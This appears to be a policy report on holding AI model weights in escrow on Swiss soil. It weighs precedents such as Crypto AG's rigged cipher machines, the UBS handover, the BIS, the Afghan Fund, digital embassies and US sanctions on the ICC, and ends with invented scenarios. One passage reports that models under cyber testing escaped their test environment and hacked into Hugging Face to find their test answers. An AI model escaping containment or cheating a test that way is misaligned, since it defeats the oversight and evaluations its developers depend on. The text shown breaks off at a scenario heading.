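| US rule of January 2025, now withdrawn | Licence needed to deposit an advanced closed American model | The same licence, but enough chips for a small site without one |
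| US rule of November 2026 | No effect | Licence for the chips if the site supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies |
| Chinese draft of October 2026 | Restrictions on depositing a listed Chinese model | The same restrictions |
| CLOUD Act | No effect unless an American company controls the files, and little use without the keys | User data, and perhaps the weights, if the site runs on an American company's cloud |

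Export controls on stored weights apply mainly before the files arrive, but each update to the deposit is a new export. A government that regretted a deposit could refuse licences for the updates and wait until the model was out of date.

Withholding hardware from a site that runs models would probably work more slowly than withholding raw materials did in 1951, because Swiss factories used up their materials every week, whereas chips last for years. If 5 per cent of a custodian's working chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, it would lose only about a quarter of its capacity in five or six years. Denying it the newer chips that larger models need would hurt sooner. So would denying it software updates, since it can stockpile spare chips but not updates that nobody has written yet.

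The more likely danger is a bargain like the one of 1951. Suppose the custodian applies for a licence for new chips and months pass without one. An American official then mentions to a Swiss colleague that the application would move faster if the custodian limited two of its beneficiaries to "essential" use. The Swiss authorities pass this on and the custodian agrees. There has been no public demand, court order or signed text, and the two beneficiaries notice only that the service has become worse.

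### What inspection shows of a quiet promise

In 1951 a communist country's buyers would have noticed that Swiss firms were turning down more orders, and trade statistics would have shown exports of certain machines levelling off or falling. But the communist government could not have told whether the cause was a promise to Washington, a policy Switzerland had chosen freely, or full order books. There was no treaty to find, and the Swiss government was ready to deny that it was cooperating.

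Depositors who inspected a modern custodian would be in a similar position. They could establish who owns the computers, where the chips come from, which licences they need and who holds the keys. This would show how much leverage a foreign government has before it uses any. They could also check the service records for states that had been getting slower answers or more refusals. But inspecting the machines would not reveal a conversation between two officials, and the custodian could easily find a plausible technical excuse for poor service.

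### Crypto AG

Governments can also obtain information by stealing it, and American codebreakers read Swiss messages from at least 1946. That spring Switzerland negotiated in Washington with the United States, Britain and France, and agreed to pay 250 million francs towards Europe's reconstruction. According to ACIPSS (2021), which reports research by the historian Adrian Hänni, the US Army's codebreakers intercepted and decrypted messages between the Swiss delegation and Bern, which kept the Americans well informed about Swiss aims and tactics. The Americans therefore knew how far the Swiss were prepared to give way.

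The United States gained this kind of access through Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. *Operation RUBICON* (2023), a legal study of the affair, traces the arrangement to an unwritten agreement in 1951 between the manufacturer Boris Hagelin and an American signals intelligence agency. Hagelin founded Crypto AG in Zug the following year. By 1957 he had agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and weaker ones to the rest. The CIA put this in writing in 1958. After 1967 American agencies designed the machines' inner workings, and the company made at least two versions, a secure one for allies and a rigged one for everybody else. The Americans could break a rigged machine's cipher in seconds, when it might otherwise have taken months.

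Hagelin sold his company, Crypto AG, to the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, on 4 June 1970. The two agencies controlled whom it hired, what it designed and whom it sold to. More than 120 governments were customers at some point. Over time the agencies also sold some allies machines whose messages they could read, though the Germans were reluctant. At its height the operation supplied over 40 per cent of the messages that the American signals agency, the NSA, decrypted by machine.

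Some buyers were harmed by using these machines. During the Camp David talks of 1978, the United States could read what Egypt was telling its Arab allies. In the Falklands War of 1982, it passed decrypted Argentine messages to Britain. The Germans left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained as sole owner until 2018.

The Crypto AG operation depended on Switzerland's reputation. The Control Delegation (GPDel), the six members of parliament who oversee the intelligence services, observed in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that companies on Swiss soil profit abroad from the country's neutral image, which makes them attractive as cover. The delegation had opened its investigation after journalists revealed the operation in February 2020.

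### What the Swiss intelligence service knew

The federal police first heard of the scheme in 1977, when Crypto's former head of research and development told them that German and American services owned the company and ordered it to weaken machines meant for foreign customers. The police asked the army's signals office to check. The office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, but did not manage to examine one, from a neighbouring country, until 1982. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor conclusively refute the charge.

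Iran then arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, for spying and held him for nine months. He came home in January 1993, the company dismissed him, and the press took up his story. In 1994 the federal police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Two of them described manipulated machines and the rest knew only rumours. The police traced the owners only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein with West German capital, and closed the case in May 1995 without establishing who owned the company.

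The Swiss foreign intelligence service, the SND, had known since the autumn of 1993 that American and German intelligence services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak encryption machines. It collected technical details and customer lists so that it could read the machines' messages itself. Yet it told the police that it had no indication of foreign services behind the company.

After the SND became a civilian agency in 2001, it secured regular access to technical information about the weak machines. GPDel found that it could do so only because the American services agreed. Within the SND, only its head and one or two others knew of this at any time. The Federal Intelligence Service succeeded the SND in 2010. Its first director learned that year that weak machines existed, and in 2017 he refused a written note that explained more. The defence minister, Viola Amherd, heard in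 August 2019 that the Swiss service had been able to exploit the machines, and the whole government learned of the affair that November.

The Control Delegation concluded that the SND and the Americans had acted by mutual consent and that the Swiss authorities therefore shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the delegation said the company had exported vulnerable machines for years.

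### The defence and its weaknesses

In November 2019, the defence ministry first said that the Swiss services had never taken part directly and had benefited only indirectly, from technical knowledge they had managed to acquire. The SND's former leaders also denied any cooperation. But a service that receives another service's secrets with its consent, and keeps quiet about the source, is helping to protect the operation. GPDel thought the Americans must have seen the advantage of letting the Swiss in on it.

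A better argument is that the SND broke no law. Its task was to gather information about foreign countries, which included reading foreign governments' messages. GPDel largely accepted this, although it found that the SND had at times gathered information about the company and its staff that it should not have collected. It also confirmed that the decrypted messages were very useful to Switzerland in several cases. But it did not accept the SND's silence during the police investigation. The SND had put its access and its relations with the Americans above the criminal inquiry, and GPDel held that only politicians had the authority to make that choice.

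The intelligence service's director also treated the case as history, telling GPDel in November 2019 that the events belonged to the Cold War and should not be overrated. But the SND learned the truth only in the autumn of 1993, after the Cold War had ended, and the CIA kept the company for another quarter century.

Another defence was that the ministers who decided neutrality policy did not know. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel told Swissinfo that the question of neutrality arises only if the authorities knew. An internal CIA history suggests that Kaspar Villiger, defence minister in the early 1990s, learned the truth about the company, but Villiger told GPDel that he did not remember hearing about its owners. GPDel could not settle the point. In any case, the SND was itself a Swiss authority, and a foreign government whose messages it was reading would be unlikely to care which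 minister had been told.

Lawyers disagree about whether Switzerland broke the law of neutrality. Oliver Diggelmann, an international lawyer in Zurich, called the affair a clear violation, because a permanently neutral state cannot act almost automatically as one side's ally. The government denies any violation. *Operation RUBICON* also considers one unlikely, unless Crypto AG supplied or serviced rigged machines for Yugoslavia around the Kosovo war of 1999 or for Iraq around the invasion of 2003. In either case Switzerland would have broken its duties, because its intelligence service knew by then that the machines were rigged. Nobody has shown that the company did either. The surviving files may not settle the question, because the Swiss services destroyed many of their records. Between 2011 and 2014 they destroyed some from foreign partner services that they should have kept.

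GPDel barely discussed neutrality, but it concluded that Swiss law still allows the Swiss intelligence service and a foreign one to work together through a company in Switzerland to gather information about other countries. The foreign service would then not be committing the Swiss offence of prohibited espionage. This conclusion ought to worry a depositor more than the affair itself, because this reading of the law would not exclude a company that held AI weights. GPDel asked the government to decide how much freedom to give the defence ministry in such operations and when to take the decision itself.

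### What Crypto's customers could have found out

Customers had the machines in their possession, which is more access than most inspectors get. But even with an insider's tip about what to look for, the Swiss army's signals office needed years to obtain a foreign machine and found only that its circuits did not quite match its manual. The weakness was part of the design, so testing more machines from the same delivery would have given the same result each time. Comparing them with the version that Switzerland or a NATO country had bought would have revealed more, although a salesman could have passed off the differences as custom features.

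Some inspections did work. Swiss specialists found and fixed weaknesses in several types of machine that Switzerland itself used, and GPDel is satisfied that Crypto AG never delivered weak machines to the Swiss authorities. Another Swiss manufacturer did sell the authorities insecure machines. The specialists succeeded because they had codebreaking skills, technical information from the intelligence service, and suppliers in Switzerland whose designs they could influence. GPDel regards the ability to check a cipher machine as inseparable from the ability to break one, so a country without codebreakers would have learned very little by inspecting its machines.

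Inspecting the product would not have revealed the owners. The Swiss police could question directors and staff on the spot, but they traced the ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. A customer also could not have found out in Zug that the Swiss intelligence service was reading the same messages.

Depositors of AI weights would have one advantage over Crypto's customers, because they know exactly what they handed over and can check at any time that the files are unchanged. But copying a file does not alter it, so an intelligence service could take a copy without inspectors finding any file changed or seal broken. Crypto's customers would have been safer if they had enciphered their messages with their own method before putting them through the machine. Depositors can likewise encrypt their files before they leave home and keep some of the keys, but this protects the weights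 only until somebody wants to run the model.

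## Would an international body on Swiss soil be harder to pressure than a bank or the state?

Crypto AG was an ordinary company, so its owners could decide what it sold and to whom. A custodian of AI weights could take a different legal form, which would affect who can give it orders. An international organisation with its own treaty is the hardest form for the Swiss authorities to reach, because they may not enter its building. But its member states can still tell it what to do, and it depends on banks and software companies that obey other governments.

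### Four legal forms

| Form | Who can order it to act | Who can review the order |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | Its owners, the Swiss authorities, and any foreign state with power over its owners, staff or bank accounts | Swiss courts for Swiss orders, foreign courts for foreign ones |
| Swiss foundation | Its trustees, the Swiss authorities, and foreign states with power over the trustees | The same courts, plus a supervisory authority that can correct the trustees |
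| Federal agency | The Swiss government, and parliament by passing a law | Hardly anyone if the depositor is a foreign state, unless the agreement provides for arbitration |
| International organisation | Its member states, through its governing body | Normally no Swiss court; arbitrators settle disputes with Switzerland |

A private company is the quickest to set up and the least protected. Switzerland can freeze the company's holdings, as it did with the crypto-assets in the April 2026 case. A foreign prosecutor can ruin the company with an indictment, as happened to Wegelin, and its owners can sell it to someone the depositor does not trust.

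A foundation has a purpose and assets but no owners, so nobody can buy it. Trustees run it, and a public authority checks that they keep to the purpose. Since 2024 the Swiss Civil Code has let beneficiaries complain to that authority about the trustees' actions or inaction, and appeal its decision to a court. This would help a beneficiary if the trustees wrongly refused to release the weights, but it would not help against sanctions, which apply to foundations as they do to companies.

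If the Swiss state held the weights, foreign courts could do little, because states are generally immune from each other's courts when they act as governments. But a great power could take its demand directly to the government, which could not say that the decision was someone else's. The state would also be bound by the strictest neutrality rules, since it may not supply a belligerent from its own stocks.

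Swiss courts offer depositors less protection than they might expect. The Federal Administrative Court cannot hear appeals against decisions on neutrality, national security or other foreign affairs unless international law gives the person concerned a right to a judge. The same rule applies at the Supreme Court. Russians on the sanctions list did get hearings, and a company that owned a model probably would too, but a foreign government that had deposited one probably would not.

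### What the Host State Act provides

The Host State Act of 2007, in force since January 2008, sets out which bodies can receive immunities in Switzerland. It covers intergovernmental organisations, international courts, treaty secretariats and several kinds of body not founded by states. The Federal Council can sign a headquarters agreement, a treaty that sets out an organisation's immunities, without parliament's approval. The organisation must be based or work in Switzerland, pursue non-profit aims of international benefit and be active in international relations, and its presence must be of special interest to Switzerland.

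A commercial escrow firm would fail this test, but a non-profit foundation might pass. Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria are both Swiss foundations with such privileges. A custodian could therefore start as a foundation and receive immunities later.

The most important privilege is inviolability. Swiss police, bailiffs and inspectors may not enter the organisation's premises without the consent of its head. The authorities also may not search, copy or seize the documents and data media that make up its archives, wherever they are. A disk in a rented data centre across town should therefore have the same protection as one in the headquarters. It is an open question whether somebody else's AI model counts as part of the archives, so a custodian's agreement should mention deposits expressly.

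Immunity from jurisdiction also stops Swiss judges from hearing claims against the organisation, and immunity from execution stops creditors from seizing its property. The organisation can waive either. Without a waiver, the beneficiary could not sue in Geneva if the custodian broke its promise. Swiss headquarters agreements usually require the organisation to offer another way of settling such disputes, normally arbitration.

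If Washington asked Switzerland to hand over or freeze a deposit held by an international body, or to identify the depositor, the Swiss government could truthfully say that it had no power to do so. It could not say that about UBS in February 2009, because FINMA could order the bank to release client files.

The protection has two gaps. Swiss headquarters agreements usually leave the Federal Council free to take measures to protect national security, after contacting the organisation if possible. A government that feared an economic disaster on the scale of 2008 might try to use that clause, much as the Supreme Court used the general police clause to justify the UBS handover. Switzerland can also end an agreement, often with two years' notice. That is much longer than the four days it took to freeze Russian assets, and long enough for most deposited models to become outdated.

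### Reserves that Argentina's creditors could not seize

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which holds reserves for central banks, has some of the strongest immunities in Switzerland. Its 1930 charter protects deposits from seizure "in time of peace and in time of war", and its 1987 headquarters agreement exempts them from any measure of execution unless the bank consents.

Two investment funds tested the immunity of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) after Argentina stopped paying its debts in 2001. NML Capital and EM Limited held unpaid Argentine bonds, and in 2009 they obtained attachment orders in Basel against money that Argentina's central bank kept at the BIS. They argued that Argentina was abusing the BIS's immunity to escape its creditors. On 12 July 2010 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court rejected their appeal, so they could not seize the deposits.

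Swiss judges must apply a headquarters agreement under the same rule that made them apply the UBS agreement. Under that rule, they decided for Argentina's central bank in July 2010 and against a UBS client three days later, because only the central bank's deposits were protected by a treaty.

The Argentine ruling is good evidence that Swiss courts will uphold immunity against private creditors, even when the creditors have a sound claim. It is much weaker evidence of how Switzerland would respond to pressure from a government, because no great power was threatening it on the creditors' behalf, and giving in would have endangered the BIS, which Switzerland wants to keep.

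Immunity also did not stop the BIS from taking decisions that hurt a depositor, which it could do without Swiss officials entering its building. In March 1939, days after German troops had occupied Prague, the BIS received an order to move about 23 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold to the account of Germany's central bank. The BIS carried out the order, which was formally valid although the Czechoslovak officials had acted under duress. In March 2022 it suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services, saying that it would not let anyone use it to get around sanctions.

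### The Fund for the Afghan People

The closest real case to an escrow on Swiss soil involves Afghan central bank reserves, some of which the BIS received in 2022. When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, American financial institutions held about seven billion dollars for the central bank, Da Afghanistan Bank. Families of people killed on 11 September 2001, and other plaintiffs with claims against the Taliban, wanted to collect from this money. In February 2022 President Biden froze it all and allowed up to half to go to a body that would use it for the Afghan people.

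The body, the Fund for the Afghan People, is a Geneva foundation created that September. The Swiss government's *Switzerland commits to Afghanistan's future* (2022) described the foundation's tasks as receiving, protecting, preserving and partly paying out the reserves. The foundation received 3.5 billion dollars and has its account at the BIS, which has no say in payments.

The United States recognised no Afghan government, so it needed somebody else to give instructions for the central bank's accounts. The State Department certified two Afghan economists: Anwar ul-Haq Ahady, who had once run the central bank, and Shah Mehrabi, a professor in Maryland who still sat on the bank's supreme council. They ordered the transfer and became the fund's first trustees. A US Treasury official and a Swiss diplomat joined them on the board. According to the Afghan Fund, those seats now belong to Jonathan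 Greenstein, a senior Treasury official, and Ambassador Leitner, who heads the Swiss foreign ministry's Asia Pacific division.

The American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, SIGAR (2024), gives the fullest account of the rules in its answers to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Every board decision must be unanimous, although a trustee may abstain without blocking it. Changes to the fund's articles also need a unanimous vote. The board appoints its own successors, except for the US representative, whom the US government chooses through any internal process it likes.

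The articles allow any payment that benefits the Afghan people. The conditions for returning the money to the central bank are not in the articles. The US Treasury and State Department set them:

- The central bank must be free from political influence and interference.
- It must have adequate controls against money laundering and terrorist financing.
- It must accept monitoring by a reputable third party.
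- A third party must first assess what the bank needs.

In late 2023 the two departments said the bank had not met these conditions. Its three top officials were senior Taliban leaders under American and UN sanctions. An assessment funded by the American aid agency USAID had found weaknesses in the bank's controls in March 2023, but the Treasury called it preliminary and wanted another. SIGAR doubted that anyone could tell when the conditions were met, and suggested that Congress ask for more detailed criteria.

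The fund's balance grew from 3.94 billion dollars at the end of 2024 to 4.11 billion a year later (Afghan Fund, 2026), because it earns interest and pays out very little. By September 2023 it had spent some of the interest on running costs and nothing on activities for Afghans. *Afghan Fund*, an article by the Swiss development organisation Alliance Sud, found the same after two years, while prices in Afghanistan were falling by nine per cent. Mehrabi told Alliance Sud that people misunderstood the rules, because the money was meant to stabilise the financial system, not to provide humanitarian aid.

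The board has been slow even to adopt its own rules. In June 2025 it planned to meet again that autumn, according to the Afghan Fund (2025), but it did not meet until June 2026, in Washington. Only then did it approve policies on payments and conflicts of interest. The Treasury had said that the fund would pay nothing out until it had a compliance programme, so before that summer the fund lacked the basic rules for making a payment. In November 2026 the Taliban's economy minister was still asking for the release of the reserves, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan’s frozen reserves* (2026).

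### Who holds the veto

Critics say that the United States moved the money to Switzerland but kept control of it. SIGAR confirmed that the Treasury's trustee could veto any payment. The American trustee also chaired the board's first three meetings, before the two Afghan trustees took over as joint chairs. *Do Afghan lives matter?* (Niland, 2026) argued that the fund should finally recapitalise the central bank, and that Afghan women and girls in particular are suffering from failed policies.

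The American veto has a reasonable purpose. The fund's articles don't mention the Taliban, and in early 2024 the fund had no specific controls to keep money away from them, so the unanimity rule was the main safeguard. Ahady told SIGAR in 2023 that the board had been less active than expected but had achieved much of its aim of preserving the assets.

The other trustees also have vetoes, which matter if Washington wants the money back. In February 2025 SIGAR said the Trump administration and Congress might want to examine returning the money to the "custody and control" of the US government, according to WTOP's *The Taliban have no legal right to multibillion dollar Afghan fund* (2025). Under the articles, the Swiss trustee alone could block that. The money was still in the fund at the end of 2025, but nobody outside the board knows whether Washington pressed for its return, so the veto may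 not have faced a real test. The two Afghan trustees owe their appointment to the State Department, though the department says they would not necessarily lose their seats if it withdrew their certification.

Moving half of the Afghan assets to Switzerland did protect that half from American courts. The half that stayed in the United States is still in dispute, and in October 2026 the attorneys general of 30 states asked the US Supreme Court to review the case, according to Ariana News' *Thirty US states seek access to Afghan assets for 9/11 victims* (2026). An American court had found in February 2022 that the plaintiffs had no hold on the half that went to Geneva. Once that money reached Basel, the immunity that had blocked Argentina's creditors also protected it.

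Under the Afghan Fund's unanimity rule, the money stays where it is whenever the trustees disagree. That suits a depositor who is mainly afraid of losing the asset, but an escrow of weights exists to make a release possible. Under the same rule, the producing state's trustee could block any release by voting no, and the model would become obsolete before the trustees agreed. A beneficiary would want the custodian to be obliged to release the weights once an agreed event occurs, unless every trustee votes to stop it, but the depositor would probably refuse those terms.

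### Digital embassies

A digital embassy is a data centre that a state controls in another country and that the host may not enter without permission. Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg, under an agreement signed in 2017. Estonia keeps many of its official records only in digital form, and cyberattacks had disrupted its government and banking websites in 2007. It wanted copies of its most important registers, including those of land and population, in a place that would survive an attack on its territory or an occupation. Under the agreement, Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises without permission, or search or seize the data there.

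Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg. The World Economic Forum is preparing a standard framework so that governments do not have to negotiate each agreement from scratch. The forum's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) describes the framework as a shared baseline for designing, governing and running such sites. Its principles cover access rights, privacy law, disputes and permission to use encryption with intermediary keys, according to Digital Watch's record of a January 2026 Davos session, *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). The forum planned to publish a draft in Jeddah that April and then consult for twelve months. On that timetable, the final text would appear no earlier than spring 2027.

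At the same session Alexandre Fasel, the state secretary at the Swiss foreign ministry, compared the framework to the Vienna Convention, the 1961 treaty on embassies. He said the term "digital embassy" was somewhat misleading but the comparison worked, because a host state may not open an embassy's documents or archives. He offered Switzerland as a host, citing its neutrality, stability and scientific expertise. Countries that accepted would also get access to Swiss computing power and to Apertus, the open Swiss model. Malaysia also presented itself as a host there, so Switzerland will have competitors, probably with cheaper land and energy.

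A digital embassy would suit a state that wanted to keep a spare copy of its own model, but it would not be an escrow. An embassy's immunity belongs to the state that sent it. If China kept a model in its digital embassy in Geneva, it could break a promise to release the model, and Swiss bailiffs could not enter to seize it. In an escrow, the immunity has to belong to the custodian, so that it protects the deposit from the depositor as well as from the host state.

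Digital embassies would also be hard to reconcile with neutrality. If Switzerland had promised never to enter a data centre, it could hardly stop a belligerent from launching cyber operations there. A digital embassy agreement would need a wartime clause, perhaps one that let the Swiss cut the site's network connection without going inside.

### The International Criminal Court's email and bank accounts

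The International Criminal Court in The Hague has a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands that makes its premises and archives inviolable. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. The order put pressure on the court without anyone entering its premises, by threatening fines and prison for anyone who gave Khan financial, material or technological support.

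Quell (2025) reported in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* that by May, British banks had blocked Khan's accounts, and he had lost access to his official email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Six senior officials had left the court over concerns about the sanctions. Contractors and campaign groups had cut back their work for the court, and a lawyer for a prosecutor working on Sudan said that the investigation had stopped.

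It remains disputed who switched off Khan's email account. Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped its services to the court and had stayed in contact with it when Khan was disconnected, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. A Microsoft lawyer later told a committee of the British Parliament that the court had made the decision, but the company then asked to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Whoever made the decision, an American order against one person was enough to make him lose his account, even though the organisation he worked for had legal immunity. The court decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Irish Legal News' *ICC to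 ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*.

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said this would cut off the court's resources and cripple its ability to operate. The sanctions bar American companies from dealing with the court and cut it off from the dollar (Quell, *'Piece by piece'*, 2026). The Treasury also issued licences that soften the effect for now, including one for transactions that keep the court running for 180 days and an exemption for information technology services (Xinhua, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court*, 2026). The State Department said the 180 days were meant to give the court's member states time to show progress on American concerns.

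Many of the court's suppliers are European, but they too can lose business in the United States. The Dutch bank ABN Amro handles the court's finances, and its share-clearing division, which has a large American business, made a net profit of 298 million euros in 2025. According to *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the bank risks fines, criminal charges or a place on the sanctions list if it keeps the court as a client after the sanctions take full effect on 7 April 2027. The Utrecht law professor Cedric Ryngaert said that the American rules were so unclear that companies could not tell whether they were covered, which itself has a chilling effect.

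The European Union could respond with its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option". Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the European Commission to activate the statute before the American licence expires. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), doubts it would work, because most companies would rather pay a European fine than lose access to the American financial system. The UBS and Wegelin cases suggest he is right about banks.

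Sexton also cited a court official's estimate that in early 2025 more than ninety per cent of the court's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies. Even a custodian that only stored encrypted files would need a bank to pay its staff. In Geneva it could not rely on the EU's blocking statute, because Switzerland is not in the EU. The Swiss government could forbid a Swiss bank from dropping the custodian, but the bank would face the same choice between Swiss and American punishment that UBS did.

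The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has as much legal immunity as the International Criminal Court but, unlike the court, has never faced American sanctions. A likely reason is that the US Federal Reserve is a member of the BIS and has seats on its board, while the United States never joined the court. Washington and Beijing would therefore each be less likely to sanction a custodian if they had a seat on its governing body. But members with that much influence would also expect a say in every release of the weights.

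## Which of these lessons carry over to AI weights?

Since 2008 powerful states have asked Switzerland for client files, frozen accounts, a route through its airspace and permission to pass on ammunition, but no one has yet asked it for an AI model. Weights differ from these in ways that affect how hard a state would press for them and how much a host would lose by complying, so the Swiss precedents apply better to some demands than to others.

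### How weights differ from money

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) explains that states might want a model's weights because, in some cases, whoever acquires them can use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. A handover of weights can't be reversed the way a confiscation of gold can, because the recipient may have made more copies. In this respect weights resemble the UBS files more than the Russian reserves. When a Swiss court ruled in January 2010 that the first UBS handover had been unlawful, the files were already in American hands. It is therefore more important for a host of weights to refuse every time, and a great power has more reason to keep trying, because it only has to succeed once.

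Weights also lose value as better models appear, so a long freeze amounts to confiscation for the beneficiary of an escrow. If a model loses half its value every six months, it loses three quarters of its value in a one-year freeze and more than 99 per cent in a four-year freeze.

A model loses value as it ages, so delay helps a depositor who fears a handover. Swiss courts held up most of the second UBS transfer for about five months, but this did the clients little good because their tax offences were just as serious afterwards. At the same assumed rate, a model would lose more than 40 per cent of its value in five months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a joint AI project could publish a model's weights once more capable models exist and the risks seem low. A custody agreement could set a date for publication, after which nobody would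 gain by pressing the host for the weights.

Anyone can spend money, but running a large model takes many advanced chips, which the great powers have and many beneficiaries do not. Even Europe has only about a tenth of the United States' operational AI computing power, according to *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026). A beneficiary without enough chips would need the custodian to run the model, and the custodian would then depend on foreign suppliers.

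Running a model also carries a risk that keeping gold does not. Hatz and colleagues recount that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cyber capability broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their test. A host that might be liable for such damage would more readily agree to a great power's request to switch a model off.

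Military value brings AI weights under export control. The American order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026 covered any export, reexport or transfer within a country, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Commerce Department counted remote use as well. Reexport means sending an American item from one foreign country to another. Washington could therefore call it a reexport if a custodian in Geneva released an American model to Brazil, or merely let Brazilian officials query it.

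The order's legal basis was doubtful. The department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and a bill before Congress would grant the power that the department assumed it had. Mayer Brown reports that a customer with employees in Canada went to court over the order. But the restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and courts seldom decide that fast, so a host could not count on American judges to remove the pressure in time.

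If the weights have military value and the beneficiary is at war, the law of neutrality also applies. It would help the host refuse a belligerent's demand for the weights, but it could also forbid a release the host had promised.

In 2009 the United States could threaten a bank whose failure might have cost Switzerland 75 to 150 billion francs. Storing a model in Geneva need not put any Swiss bank at risk, so Switzerland would start from a stronger position as a custodian of AI weights. However, a great power could still threaten something unrelated to the weights, such as Swiss exports. Switzerland would also have less self-interest in resisting. When it refused to confiscate Russian assets, it was protecting a banking industry that depends on foreigners' trust, whereas a custodian of weights would employ few people and earn little.

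### A test of when a host gives in

The Swiss cases fit the rule that a host gives in when the expected damage from refusing exceeds the loss from complying. The expected damage is the threatened harm that the host could avoid by complying, multiplied by the chance that the great power carries out the threat. The loss from complying consists of liability to the depositor or beneficiary, damage to the host's reputation, and retaliation by the other side.

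In February 2009 even a small chance that UBS would be indicted was enough for Switzerland to hand over the names of 255 of the bank's clients. No foreign government would retaliate on the clients' behalf, because their own government was demanding the names. Meeting the later demand for as many as 52,000 accounts would have done Switzerland much more harm, so it resisted until the number fell to about 4,450 and then complied. A host can respond to a demand by bargaining it down until complying would do it less harm than refusing.

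Switzerland froze Russian assets in 2022, when refusing would have isolated it from nearly all its neighbours and main trading partners. Russia's retaliation was mild, though the Swiss government could not be sure of that beforehand. Switzerland refused to confiscate the assets, which would have done it more harm than freezing them because it meant breaking Swiss constitutional law and alarming other foreign owners. The pressure to confiscate was also weaker, since the countries calling for it disagreed among themselves.

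In March 2026 Switzerland had less to lose by refusing American aircraft than by letting them through. The United States could send them by another route, so a refusal was unlikely to bring much retaliation. Letting them through would have broken a clear rule and endangered the Swiss role as an intermediary between Washington and Tehran.

A rule like this is easy to fit to past cases, because there are only five of them and nobody can measure damage to a reputation. The outcome also depends on the host's own estimates, which may be wrong. The Swiss government, for example, never learned whether the Americans would have indicted UBS. The rule is still useful because it shows that the designers of an escrow can reduce the damage from refusing, raise the loss from complying, or make the host unable to comply.

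A treaty could make it more costly for Switzerland to surrender the weights by requiring a deposit that it would forfeit if it did. Patell and Guest note that large pledges of this kind are politically impossible and small ones do not deter. To outweigh a ten per cent chance of the losses that Switzerland feared in 2009, the pledge would have to exceed 7.5 to 15 billion francs. No government is likely to deposit that much to guard someone else's weights.

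### Invented scenario: Washington demands a Chinese model

This scenario and the next two are invented, and the judgements about them are inferences from the earlier cases. In all three, a private Swiss foundation holds the weights and all the keys.

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a Chinese company has deposited its best closed model in Geneva for the benefit of several Asian states. Washington says the developer copied American technology and threatens to raise tariffs on Swiss goods to 39 per cent, the rate it imposed in 2025, unless Switzerland hands over the weights. Swiss officials estimate that the tariffs would cost ten billion francs and have a 20 per cent chance of being imposed, so the expected cost of refusing is two billion.

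If Switzerland complied, China could retaliate against Swiss companies, the developer could sue, and other depositors would leave. These losses could easily exceed two billion francs. Unlike the UBS clients, this depositor also has a powerful government behind it. Switzerland would probably refuse an open handover. A threat on the scale of 2009 might change that, as might evidence that the model was stolen, because Swiss law protects property of unlawful origin much less.

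The Swiss authorities would probably look for a smaller concession than handing over the weights. They could tell Washington who the beneficiaries are, or end the arrangement and return the weights to Beijing. Returning them would satisfy Washington if it mainly wanted to keep the model from the beneficiaries, and would do little harm to Switzerland's relations with the depositor.

A secret handover would cost the host even less, because most of the loss comes only if somebody finds out. Suppose complying openly would cost four billion francs. If a secret copy had a one in ten chance of being discovered, the expected loss would be 400 million, well below the two billion at stake in refusing. The owners of Crypto AG kept their secret for almost fifty years. A public refusal should therefore not reassure a depositor too much.

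### Invented scenario: the EU freezes a release

A European company has deposited a model's weights with a Swiss custodian, and one of the beneficiaries is a state that later attacks its neighbour. The EU puts that state's technology ministry on its sanctions list and asks Switzerland to stop the custodian from releasing the weights to it.

Switzerland would almost certainly do so. It has followed the EU in freezing assets since 2022, its law provides for it, and the beneficiary could do little in return. This is the most certain of the three judgements because Switzerland would only be repeating what it has already done.

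Whether Switzerland could act in time is less certain. It froze assets within four days of the invasion of Ukraine, but took about four months to implement the EU's 19th package fully. A custodian can send a file in hours, so the release might happen before the freeze. Knowing this, the EU would press for an immediate order, and the beneficiary would demand the model as soon as it expected sanctions, perhaps before it attacked. A waiting period between the demand and the release would give Switzerland time to react, but it would also delay honest beneficiaries who needed the model quickly.

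If the attacked state were also a beneficiary, the rule of equal treatment might keep the weights from its army too, and the EU's request would then hurt the state the EU wanted to help.

### Invented scenario: Beijing demands a release that Washington opposes

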